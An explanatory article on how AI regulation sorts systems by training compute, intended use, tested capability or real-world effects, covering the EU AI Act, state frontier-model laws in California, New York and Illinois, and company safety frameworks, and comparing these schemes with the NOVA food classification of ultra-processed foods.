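# Classifying AI systems by how they were made or by what they do

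## What does it mean to sort AI by how it was made or by what it does?

Rules for artificial intelligence (AI) rarely treat all of it alike. Spam filters, chatbots and programs that screen job applications all count as AI, and a regulator who demanded safety tests, audits and incident reports for every one of them would spend most of the effort on spam filters. So lawmakers, and companies writing policies for their own products, divide AI into classes and attach heavier duties to some than to others. Broadly, they can sort systems by how they were made or by what they do. The first approach looks at how much computing power the developer used for training, what the training cost and which methods the developer used. The second looks at what the finished product does, which involves more than one question.

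A tier is a class with its own set of duties. Lawmakers can fill a tier by listing its members or by setting a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. The report gives the example of American banking law, which treats banks with $250 billion or more in assets as "systemically important" and requires closer supervision of them. Assets are a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for the damage that a bank's collapse would do, which is hard to measure. Most risks rise gradually, but the extra scrutiny starts at one point, so a bank with $249 billion avoids it despite being nearly as dangerous.

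### A hiring tool and the model inside it

To build a tool that ranks job applicants, a software company might license a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. The company would then write instructions for the model to score résumés against a job description, connect it to an employer's database of applications, and give recruiters a screen showing the ranking.

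The model is one part of this tool, and the whole tool is an AI system. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the boundary between model and system ambiguous in many of them. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses those numbers). A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act, in the copy at *AI Act Documents*, similarly requires a model to have further components, such as a user interface, before it counts as a system.

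The distinction determines who is responsible for what. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the maker of the underlying model because components they had added drew out the behaviour. Classification also separates the model from the system built on it. Rules about training mostly apply to models and rules about use mostly apply to systems, so the hiring tool can be in one class and the model inside it in another.

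### Sorting the tool six ways

A production criterion sorts AI by how the developer made the model. The most common is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, which are calculations on the kind of number computers use for fractions and very large values). The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP, a total that would take about 317 years on one chip performing 10^15 operations a second, or less than twelve days on ten thousand such chips. If the developer of the hiring tool's model used 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train it, the model is above that threshold, and it would still be above it inside a recipe app. If the software company had instead licensed a model trained with a hundredth of the compute, that model would fall below the threshold, even though the tool would still rank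 the same applicants for the same jobs.

Training method is also a production criterion. A rule might single out models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for good answers, or by distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Such a rule would put the hiring tool in the same class as a mathematics tutor whose model was trained the same way. The two production criteria can classify the same model differently, since a distilled model may gain much of the stronger model's skill from a smaller training run. Bommasani and colleagues count distillation among the practices that make compute harder to account for.

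Autonomy is harder to assign to either category. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats it as a design decision. The paper defines an agent as software that contains one or more models and takes actions in some environment, and its autonomy as the extent to which its developer designed it to operate without the user's involvement. The five levels are based on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The hiring tool could be at the lowest or the highest level with the same model. At the lowest, a recruiter reads the applications and occasionally asks the tool for a summary. At the highest, the tool rejects people and sends the emails while the recruiter looks through a log.

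But one can also observe autonomy in use. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports how long its programming agent, Claude Code, works before it stops. The median stretch was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose smoothly across new model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. New users let the agent act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. A rule based on measured autonomy could therefore put the same product in different classes depending on who uses it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) makes a related distinction, using one scale for what an agent is technically able to do and another for how much autonomy an organisation allows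 it.

A use criterion sorts AI systems by the purpose intended by the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. The AI Act's high-risk class works mainly this way. Under the definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) class as high-risk a tool very close to the one described here, which matches and ranks applicants to produce lists such as "top 5 candidates". The tool remains high-risk even if recruiters can override the ranking, because human involvement does not change what the system is for. The draft exempts a tool that writes job descriptions from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter supplies, because it is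 a narrow procedural aid. If that tool also rates applicants' CVs against the description it wrote, it becomes high-risk, even though both versions could run on the same model.

A capability criterion sorts AI systems by what they can do when tested. For a hiring tool, one test is whether it can ignore an applicant's name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen language models pairs of applicant profiles that were identical except for the name, one distinctively Black and one distinctively White, and asked whether each applicant should get a telephone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, recommended interviews for applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. No later model significantly favoured White names; four showed no clear gap and the rest favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Size would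 have been a misleading guide to this risk for two of the models, because Llama-3.1-8B had that largest gap, while the much larger Llama-3.3-70B had a gap of 0.16 points, indistinguishable from zero.

Those results come from models answering one fixed question. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, argue that an employer needs to test the configured system. They ran four language models on 210 résumés for 14 job roles, asking for a pass/fail verdict, a score, a comparison of two applicants or a ranked list. Scores generally tracked differences in qualifications better than pass/fail verdicts did. When a model compared two applicants, the order in which it received the résumés affected its choice, which is a problem for a tool meant to rank applicants. They found little or no bias based on applicants' names. Their models and questions differed from those of Gao and colleagues,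 which may explain the contrast, and gaps of under one percentage point are hard to detect without thousands of pairs. A test result describes a model in a particular configuration, so a different configuration needs its own test.

The remaining option is an effect criterion, which sorts systems by how many people they reach in use and what incidents they have caused. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the hiring tool could qualify. Such evidence tends to come late and be disputed. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells widely used screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling allows the claims to proceed but does not establish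 that they are true.

### Three meanings of "what it does"

"What it does" can thus mean what the provider intends, what testers measure, or what happens to people, and a system can look harmless in one sense and worrying in another. Suppose a recruiter pastes résumés into a general chatbot and asks for a ranking. If the chatbot's provider has clearly and consistently excluded hiring from its purposes, the chatbot is not high-risk by intended use, even though it is ranking applicants. A European Commission draft tries to narrow this gap by treating providers as intending high-risk uses if they present a system as good for almost anything and do not consistently rule those uses out. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not help if the marketing promotes the use. A business that changes a system's intended purpose to a high-risk one can also become responsible for the provider's duties.

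The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. A tool for ranking applicants is high-risk as soon as its provider puts it on the market, before it has ranked anyone and regardless of its test scores. A tool that passes every test for bias based on applicants' names may still give lower scores to people who took years off to care for a relative, if nobody thought to test for that.

Intended use is appealing partly because the provider knows it before the first sale, so the duties can apply before anyone is harmed. Bommasani and colleagues make a similar point about thresholds for models. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can evaluate the model only once it exists and learn its impact only after release. The earlier measures are available then because they are further removed from the harm. In that respect intended use is also a proxy, even though it belongs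 on the "what it does" side.

### How to judge a classification

Nutrition researchers have argued for years about NOVA, a comparable scheme that sorts foods into four groups by the extent and purpose of their industrial processing. Critics object that its groups mix unlike foods, that people disagree about which foods belong in each group, and that a food's group may predict harm poorly. A classification of AI can be checked for the same three problems.

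A class passes the test of likeness if its members resemble one another in the respects that matter for the duties they share. The AI Act's high-risk list covers tools that rank applicants, tools that evaluate students' learning and systems used in managing the water supply. A duty to check for unfair treatment of individuals suits the first two well but has much less to do with keeping water running. Some variety is harmless, and a class fails only when the same duties no longer fit its members.

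Agreement between raters is the next test, and raw percentages flatter it. Suppose two people each sort the same 100 AI systems, each calls 30 of them high-risk, and they give the same answer on 70:

| | Second rater: high-risk | Second rater: not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| **First rater: high-risk** | 15 | 15 |
| **First rater: not high-risk** | 15 | 55 |

Seventy per cent sounds respectable. Yet two people who handed out 30 high-risk labels each at random would agree fairly often too. Both would say "high-risk" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of cases and both would say "not high-risk" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which makes 0.58 by luck alone. The statistic kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to full agreement the raters covered:

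kappa = (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.29

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means full agreement, so these raters are much nearer to chance. In the table, at least one rater put each of 45 systems in the stricter class, but both raters put only 15 there. Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If each rater had called 50 systems high-risk and they had still agreed on 70, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.40.

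Raters can agree perfectly while sorting by something irrelevant. Two officials who read the same compute figure in the same document will always put the model in the same class, giving a kappa of 1, but that class may not contain the dangerous models. Predictive validity is how well membership of a class predicts the outcome the class is meant to track. It can be measured by sensitivity, the share of dangerous systems that the rule flags, and positive predictive value, the share of flagged systems that are dangerous.

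If 10 of the 100 systems are dangerous and a rule flags 30, including 8 of the dangerous ones, its sensitivity is 80% and its positive predictive value is 8 out of 30, or about 27%. The heavier duties then apply to 22 harmless systems and miss 2 dangerous ones. A stricter threshold that flagged only 10 systems, 5 of them dangerous, would bring both figures to 50%. Flagging every system would catch all the dangerous ones but wouldn't help the regulator decide where to look. A high positive predictive value is harder to achieve when dangerous systems are rare. If only one of the 100 is dangerous and the rule catches it among 30 flagged, sensitivity is 100% but positive predictive value is about 3%.

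Both figures depend on how someone defines "dangerous." For the hiring tool, it could mean a measured gap in who gets an interview, a complaint that a court upholds, or an uncounted number of qualified people turned away. A rule can do well under one definition and badly under another.

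## What do today's laws and company policies sort by?

The European Union's AI Act sorts systems mainly by intended use. It sorts general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and serve as parts of many systems, by capability, and uses training compute as a proxy for it. California, New York and Illinois sort models by training compute and then their developers by revenue. The leading AI companies' safety policies sort models by what tests show they can do. Few of these rules rely on a single criterion, and the mix affects which systems each one covers.

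### What the AI Act bans

The European Commission's *AI Act* page sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. Article 5 bans the nine practices in the top level, including social scoring, collecting faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Most of the bans depend on what someone does with a system and where. For example, an employer generally may not use software that infers its staff's emotions from their faces. Elsewhere the same software is legal but high-risk, the next level down.

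The ninth ban works differently. It was added by Regulation 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, and applies from 2 December 2026. It covers systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider breaks the ban if the system's intended purpose is to produce such material. Even without that intention, a provider breaks it if the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make such material a foreseeable and repeatable result and the safeguards are inadequate. A general image generator could therefore fall under the ban because of how its developer built it and what it can do. If the ban depended only on intended purpose, a provider could easily escape it by stating a different one. For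 organisations that use these systems, the ban does depend only on purpose.

### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 6, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, classes a system as high-risk by either of two routes. The product route covers AI that is itself a product, or a safety component of one, under the EU product laws listed in Annex I. It applies only if those laws require an outside body to check the product before it goes on sale, so its threshold comes from older law. The Commission gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery.

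The 2026 amendment narrowed the product route. An AI feature that only assists the user, improves performance or adds convenience does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An outside check does not count toward high-risk status if the law requires it only because of something like radio interference. The amendment also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act's duties do not apply directly, so the AI in an industrial press could be classified as high-risk without being directly subject to most of the usual high-risk duties.

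The list route covers the uses in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Nearly every entry in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* refers to systems "intended to be used" for some purpose. The entries are narrower than the areas. For example, they include software that scores people's creditworthiness but not software that detects financial fraud. The employment entry covers targeting job advertisements, filtering applications, evaluating candidates, making decisions on promotion and dismissal, and monitoring people at work.

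Whether a tool is high-risk can also depend on who controls it, so the same ranking program could be high-risk in one setting and not in another. On the European Commission's *Employment* page, a tool that ranks vacancies for a job seeker falls outside the high-risk list if the job seeker runs it and only the job seeker sees the results. An employment agency's tool that suggests vacancies to job seekers is high-risk because it affects which openings they see.

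The Act uses a system's purpose to decide whether it needs heavier duties, but some rules for high-risk systems also depend on how the system was made. The data-quality duties apply in full only to systems that use models trained on data; for other systems, they cover only the data used in testing. The 2026 amendment added a list of codes that specify which kinds of AI an inspection body is qualified to assess. Some codes refer to uses, such as emotion recognition, and others to techniques, such as symbolic AI (programs that reason with explicit rules), machine learning on text, and generative AI.

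### The exemption and the profiling rule

A system on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk class. Article 6(3) exempts it if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. The provider must intend it for at least one of four kinds of task:

- a narrow procedural task;
- improving the result of something a person has already done;
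- finding patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment;
- preparing for an assessment that someone else will make.

The Commission's employment examples show how fine the distinctions are. Tools are exempt if they schedule interviews, check whether an applicant's professional licence is genuine, or copy information from CVs into a database for recruiters to search. If the last tool also ranked the people in the database by how well they fitted a job, it would match the Commission's leading example of a high-risk recruitment system. According to *Employment Spotlight*, by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, human review counts only as evidence that the system's task is narrow, preparatory or an improvement on finished work.

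Any listed system that profiles people is high-risk, even if its task seems minor enough to be exempt. EU data-protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. The Commission applies the rule to a tool that runs background checks and gives each applicant a risk score. The tool would still be high-risk if its provider described it as merely preparing material for a recruiter, because the rule depends on what the software does with personal data.

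Providers make the initial classification themselves. A provider who concludes that a listed system is not high-risk must write down the reasons before selling it, register the system, and show the assessment to the authorities on request. Two providers with similar tools could reach different conclusions, and the European Commission's guidelines are partly meant to prevent that. Article 6 required the Commission to publish them by 2 February 2026, but it released a draft on 19 May 2026 and still presents it as a draft. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports in *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* that the consultation closed on 23 July after an extension and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines are not law, but authorities are likely to start from them.

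### Transparency duties and the new dates

Systems with disclosure duties under Article 50 sit below the high-risk class. The main duties are telling people they are dealing with a chatbot, building a detectable mark into AI-generated content, and labelling that content (Tech Jack Solutions, 2026). These duties depend on what a system does in front of people, and they can also apply to high-risk systems. If the hiring tool also interviewed applicants by chat, its provider would have to meet both sets of rules. The disclosure duties began on 2 August 2026, but the amendment gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to mark their output.

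The high-risk duties include standards for data quality, technical documentation, a quality-management system, cybersecurity and monitoring after sale. They were due to begin in August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for products, but the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

The postponement matters because the Act treats older systems leniently. If a high-risk system is on the market before the duties for it start, they apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Two identical tools for private employers would therefore have different obligations if one launched in November 2027 and the other in January 2028. The Act would be sorting them by launch date, not by how they were made or what they do. This rule is meant to spare existing products a sudden change,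 but it will leave some of the oldest hiring tools with the fewest duties.

### Models with systemic risk

The AI Act sorts models separately from the systems built on them. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) adds that a smaller, more efficient variant of a general-purpose model also counts, even if it would not meet the test on its own.

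Some of these models belong to a higher class, models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes the 2026 changes, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", assessed with technical tools such as benchmarks. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Many summaries give the rule as "more than 10^25 FLOP", but training compute above that threshold only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities. The legal test is therefore capability, and compute is a proxy for it.

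In practice, the presumption determines who has to make the case about a model's capabilities. A model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to belong to the class, so its developer must notify the Commission but can contest the classification with evidence about the model's capabilities. The presumption doesn't cover a model that took only 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which still belongs to the class if its capabilities are high enough, but someone has to establish that they are. Because the test compares a model with the most advanced ones, a model could also stop meeting it as others improve, even if the model itself never changes.

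The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientific experts. It must find that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those in the main test, and Annex XIII lists what it must consider. The first criteria concern how the model was made, and cover the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and training compute. SpringLex's *Annex XIII* (2024) lets the Commission use estimated cost, training time or energy use in place of a compute figure. The next criteria are the kinds of input and output the model handles, its benchmark results, its autonomy and the tools it can use. The last criteria concern how many users the model has. The Act presumes a large impact on the market when at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to a model. A model with modest training compute could enter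 the class partly because so many businesses rely on it.

The definition of systemic risk, as quoted in SpringLex's *Article 51*, also mixes criteria, combining high-impact capabilities with a model's reach and its actual or foreseeable harm to health, security, rights or society. Developers of models in this class must test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Article 51 lets the Commission change the compute threshold as training methods and chips improve, but the text in force in July 2026 still had the original figure.

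### Compute and revenue in three American states

The American state laws make compute part of the definition of a frontier model, rather than just grounds for a presumption. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU figure. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) counts the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major modification by the developer. A model above the threshold is a frontier model even if it performs poorly, and the law has no equivalent of the EU procedure for contesting the classification with test results.

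Before the state laws, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the same figure to decide which developers had to report to the federal government, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes. The order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, so it sorted by the kind of training data as well as the amount of compute. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

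SB 53 then divides developers by revenue. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a short report when it releases one, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A "large" frontier developer, with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, through routes such as weapons assistance or a model escaping its developer's control.

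Revenue describes the developer, not how a model was made or what it does. Suppose a start-up with $50 million in revenue trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It would have to publish the release report and report incidents, but it would not need a framework, although a company with revenue above the threshold would need one for an identical model. One of the law's stated aims is to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, though according to its findings, those companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future. The revenue condition goes further than that aim because it also exempts small companies at the frontier from the framework requirement. Revenue may still be a reasonable condition for duties that need a large staff, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is.

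New York signed its own law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 and soon amended it. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that the amendments bring the law closer to California's and take effect on 1 January 2027. The original act defined large developers by compute. The amendments use revenue instead, which narrows the group with extra duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The Assembly's version of the amending bill, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds as California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before operating a frontier model in the state.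 It exempts accredited universities in the state doing academic research.

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which closely matches the other two states' definitions and thresholds but also requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version that predates final passage, starts both the safety framework and the yearly audit in 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Incident reports are due within 72 hours, as in New York.

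California's thresholds may change, because from January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend updates. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that only the legislature can adopt them. The department has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Those considerations favour numbers such as compute and revenue over capability test results.

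### Capability thresholds in company policies

The state laws also use capability, but they let companies set the thresholds. A large developer must explain in its framework how it defines and assesses capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The laws select companies by compute and revenue, and each company then decides which capabilities call for stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in 2023, pairs capability thresholds with sets of safeguards. In the May 2025 version, one threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. That month, Anthropic had not shown that Claude Opus 4 had reached the weapons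 threshold, but it applied stricter safeguards to the model because it could not rule this out. A revision in February 2026 separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it recommended for the whole industry.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, tracked three areas in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model has "High" capability in an area if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could create unprecedented ones. The framework requires safeguards before the release of a model with High capability, and also during development if the capability is Critical, since such a model could be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it.

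Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels" in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which are the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. The September 2025 version covered weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people and the acceleration of AI research.

None of the three companies puts a model in a higher class merely because its training used a lot of compute, but compute can determine when they test a model. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a new model needed a full assessment if it was at least a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that also accounts for better training methods.

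These policies began as voluntary commitments, but state laws now give them some legal force. California requires a large developer to follow its own framework and to publish a justification within 30 days of any major change to it. The New York bill allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and a company's failure to follow its own framework counts as a violation. Companies therefore have a reason to promise less, because demanding thresholds carry more legal risk than vague ones.

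### One hiring tool under every rule

The table shows how these rules apply to the applicant-ranking tool from the previous section and to the model inside it, which took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

| Instrument | Criterion | Value | Duty triggered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Use; design and capability also count for the newest ban | Nine practices | Do not sell or use | Tool: not banned |
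| AI Act, Article 6(1) | Use, plus product law | Safety component or product that needs an outside check | High-risk duties from August 2028 | Tool: not covered |
| AI Act, Article 6(2) | Use | Uses in eight areas, with exemptions | High-risk duties from December 2027 | Tool: high-risk |
| AI Act, Article 50 | What the system does in front of people | Chatting with people, generating content | Disclosure, marking or labelling | Tool: depends on its features |
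| AI Act, Article 51 | Capability, presumed from compute | More than 10^25 FLOP for the presumption | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Model: presumed to pose systemic risk |
| California, New York and Illinois | Compute | More than 10^26 operations | Release report; incident reports within 15 days (California) or 72 hours | Model: not covered |
| The same three laws | Compute and revenue | Also more than $500 million a year | Safety framework; yearly audit in Illinois | Model: not covered |
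| Company policies | Capability | Set by each company | Stronger safeguards | Model: depends on its test results |

The tool is high-risk because its provider sells it for ranking applicants. The exemption would not apply, since the ranking influences who gets a job and the tool uses personal data to evaluate individuals. If the model's developer persuaded the Commission that the model had no high-impact capabilities, the model would leave the systemic-risk class, but the tool would still be high-risk.

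The AI Act links the two classifications by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Under the 2026 amendment, supervision also depends on whether the same company is behind both the model and the system. The EU's AI Office would generally supervise the hiring tool if the model's developer sold it, whereas national authorities generally supervise a tool from a separate software company.

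In the United States, the same model falls below the threshold in all three states. A successor trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would exceed it, but the developer's new duties would have little to do with hiring. Unfairly rejecting qualified applicants, no matter how many, does not meet these laws' definition of a catastrophic risk.

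## What happened when foods were sorted by how they were made?

NOVA classifies foods by how they are made. Nutrition researchers had mostly judged foods by what they contain, such as sugar, saturated fat, salt and fibre. In 2009 Nupens, a nutrition research centre at the University of São Paulo in Brazil, published a commentary arguing that the problem was less the foods or nutrients than what industry does to them. The resulting classification quickly influenced policy. Brazil's Ministry of Health made eating less ultra-processed food the central recommendation of its 2014 dietary guidelines, according to *Nova food classification system*. At that point the evidence came from surveys that recorded people's diets and weights at the same time. Researchers in other countries did not apply NOVA to studies lasting many years until later.

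### Four groups and a list of marker ingredients

The current version appears in the medical journal *The Lancet*, where Monteiro, Louzada and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-processed foods and human health*, sort everything people eat into four groups:

- unprocessed or minimally processed foods, such as fresh fruit, frozen vegetables and pasteurised milk;
- processed culinary ingredients, such as oil, butter, sugar and salt, which people cook with but don't eat on their own;
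- processed foods, such as cheese, tinned fish and simple breads, which manufacturers make by adding salt, sugar or oil to foods from the first group, much as a home cook would;
- ultra-processed foods, such as soft drinks, sausages, flavoured yogurt and most packaged bread, which manufacturers assemble from cheap extracts of foods together with additives.

The definition of ultra-processed food covers purpose as well as technique. It describes branded products that companies design to replace home-made meals and maximise profit. Packets don't state a company's purpose, and manufacturers don't disclose their techniques, so researchers look for markers in the ingredient list. Some markers are substances that hardly anyone but a manufacturer uses, such as protein isolates, modified starches and mechanically separated meat. The others are additives that change how food looks, tastes or feels,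 such as colours, flavours, emulsifiers and non-sugar sweeteners. A single marker is enough to reclassify a food, so adding an emulsifier to a processed loaf of wholewheat flour, water, yeast and salt makes it ultra-processed. Preservatives don't count as markers, because ordinary processed foods contain them too.

The ingredient list is therefore a proxy for processing, which is itself a proxy for harm to health. Training compute is likewise a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for danger, and in both cases either proxy can fail even when the other works.

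### Cola and breakfast cereal in one class

The ultra-processed group includes cola, hot dogs, packaged wholemeal bread, infant formula and plant-based burgers, and critics object that these have too little in common to share a health warning. *Are all ultra-processed foods bad?* (Louie, 2025) compares two kinds of popcorn with almost the same nutrients. One contains corn, oil and salt and counts as processed, while the other counts as ultra-processed because it also contains natural flavours and colours. By Louie's reading, a cereal that is 85% wheat bran is ultra-processed too, only because the manufacturer shapes and cooks it under pressure in a machine that home cooks don't have.

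Differences in ingredients would matter less if the foods had similar effects on health. Most of the evidence on effects comes from cohort studies, in which researchers record what people eat and follow them for years to see who falls ill. Researchers usually report the results as hazard ratios, which compare rates of illness. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.25 means a rate 25% higher. Louie describes two analyses from 2024 that split ultra-processed foods into subgroups. One covered more than 206,000 Americans over nearly three decades, and the other covered 311,892 Europeans over about eleven years.

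| | American cohorts: cardiovascular disease | European cohort: type 2 diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| **All ultra-processed food** | 1.11 | 1.17 for each 10% increase in intake |
| **Foods with higher rates** | Sugary drinks, processed meat (up to 1.25) | Sweetened drinks, animal-based products, ready meals, savoury snacks (1.16 to 2.77) |
| **Foods with lower rates** | Bread, cold cereals, yogurt and dairy desserts, some savoury snacks (down to 0.87) | Bread, biscuits, breakfast cereals, plant-based alternatives (0.46 to 0.89) |

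In both analyses, the figure for the whole group averages foods with figures above 1 and foods with figures below 1. Sugary drinks and processed meat seem to account for much of the risk, but bread and cereal are also classed as ultra-processed. Louie concludes that advice should target the worst foods instead of the whole group. The finer categories aren't entirely reliable either. Savoury snacks were associated with less heart disease in some of the American results and with more diabetes in the European ones. Louie also warns that people who eat different kinds of ultra-processed food may differ in ways the researchers didn't measure. For example, someone who chooses bran cereal may look after their health more than someone who drinks cola.

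Monteiro and colleagues accept that ultra-processed foods vary widely, and that ultra-processed yogurt or bread may be better than soft drinks. But they argue that the ultra-processed version of each kind of food is worse than its alternative, so that a flavoured yogurt thickened with modified starch, for example, is worse than plain yogurt with fresh fruit. They allow for possible exceptions, such as infant formula compared with cow's milk.

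This claim is compatible with the cohort results, because those compared people who ate more packaged cereal with people who ate less, not packaged cereal with porridge. But it supports a narrower rule than many people take from NOVA. That rule would help a shopper choose between two loaves of bread, though it gives a government little reason to treat the worse loaf like cola.

A 2026 paper in *Nature Food* takes a different view. Its lead author, Neha Khandpur, argues in the EWUU Institute for Preventive Health's *The validity and utility of Nova and the concept of ultra-processed foods* that most things nutrition researchers study are mixed, and that ultra-processed foods are a valuable category because of how consistently it predicts harm from whole diets. If she is right, variety within the category is acceptable, and the case for NOVA depends on whether people can apply it and how well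 it predicts harm.

### Do specialists agree on what is ultra-processed?

In *Ultra-processed foods* (2022), Braesco, Souchon and colleagues asked French food and nutrition specialists to sort foods into NOVA's four groups in an online survey. Everyone had the group descriptions published by NOVA's creators. The analysis included 159 people who sorted 120 packaged products with full ingredient lists, and 177 who sorted 111 generic foods, such as "apple" or "soda", without ingredient lists. Many people did both. Kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.32 for the packaged products and 0.34 for the generic foods. Everyone agreed on only three packaged products and one generic food.

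Those figures obscure how often the specialists agreed. They put one cluster of 90 packaged products in the ultra-processed group in 91% of assignments. Because 80% of all answers for packaged products were "ultra-processed", two specialists would agree about two-thirds of the time by chance alone, which makes a high kappa hard to reach. The published shares imply that two specialists picked at random would agree on roughly 77% of the packaged products but only about 56% of the generic foods, even though the two kappas are nearly the same. Braesco and colleagues were surprised that ingredient information didn't improve consistency, but the packaged and generic lists contained different foods, so comparing them can't really settle whether that information helps.

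Most of the disagreement was about the other 30 packaged products. In one cluster of 24, more than half of them breads or bread-like foods, answers split mainly between processed and ultra-processed. The other six, all plain dairy products, were scattered across all four groups. NOVA's text was part of the cause. It gave unsweetened yogurt as an example of a minimally processed food, but it also listed fermentation as a sign of processed food and described casein and whey, which yogurt often contains, as found only in ultra-processed products. The *Lancet* version now counts non-alcoholic fermentation as minimal processing, which removes one of these contradictions and shows that better drafting can fix some of the problem.

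The specialists mostly didn't notice that their answers were open to dispute, reporting low or very low confidence in fewer than 10% of them. Asking officials to flag the cases they find difficult may therefore miss many of the cases on which they would disagree.

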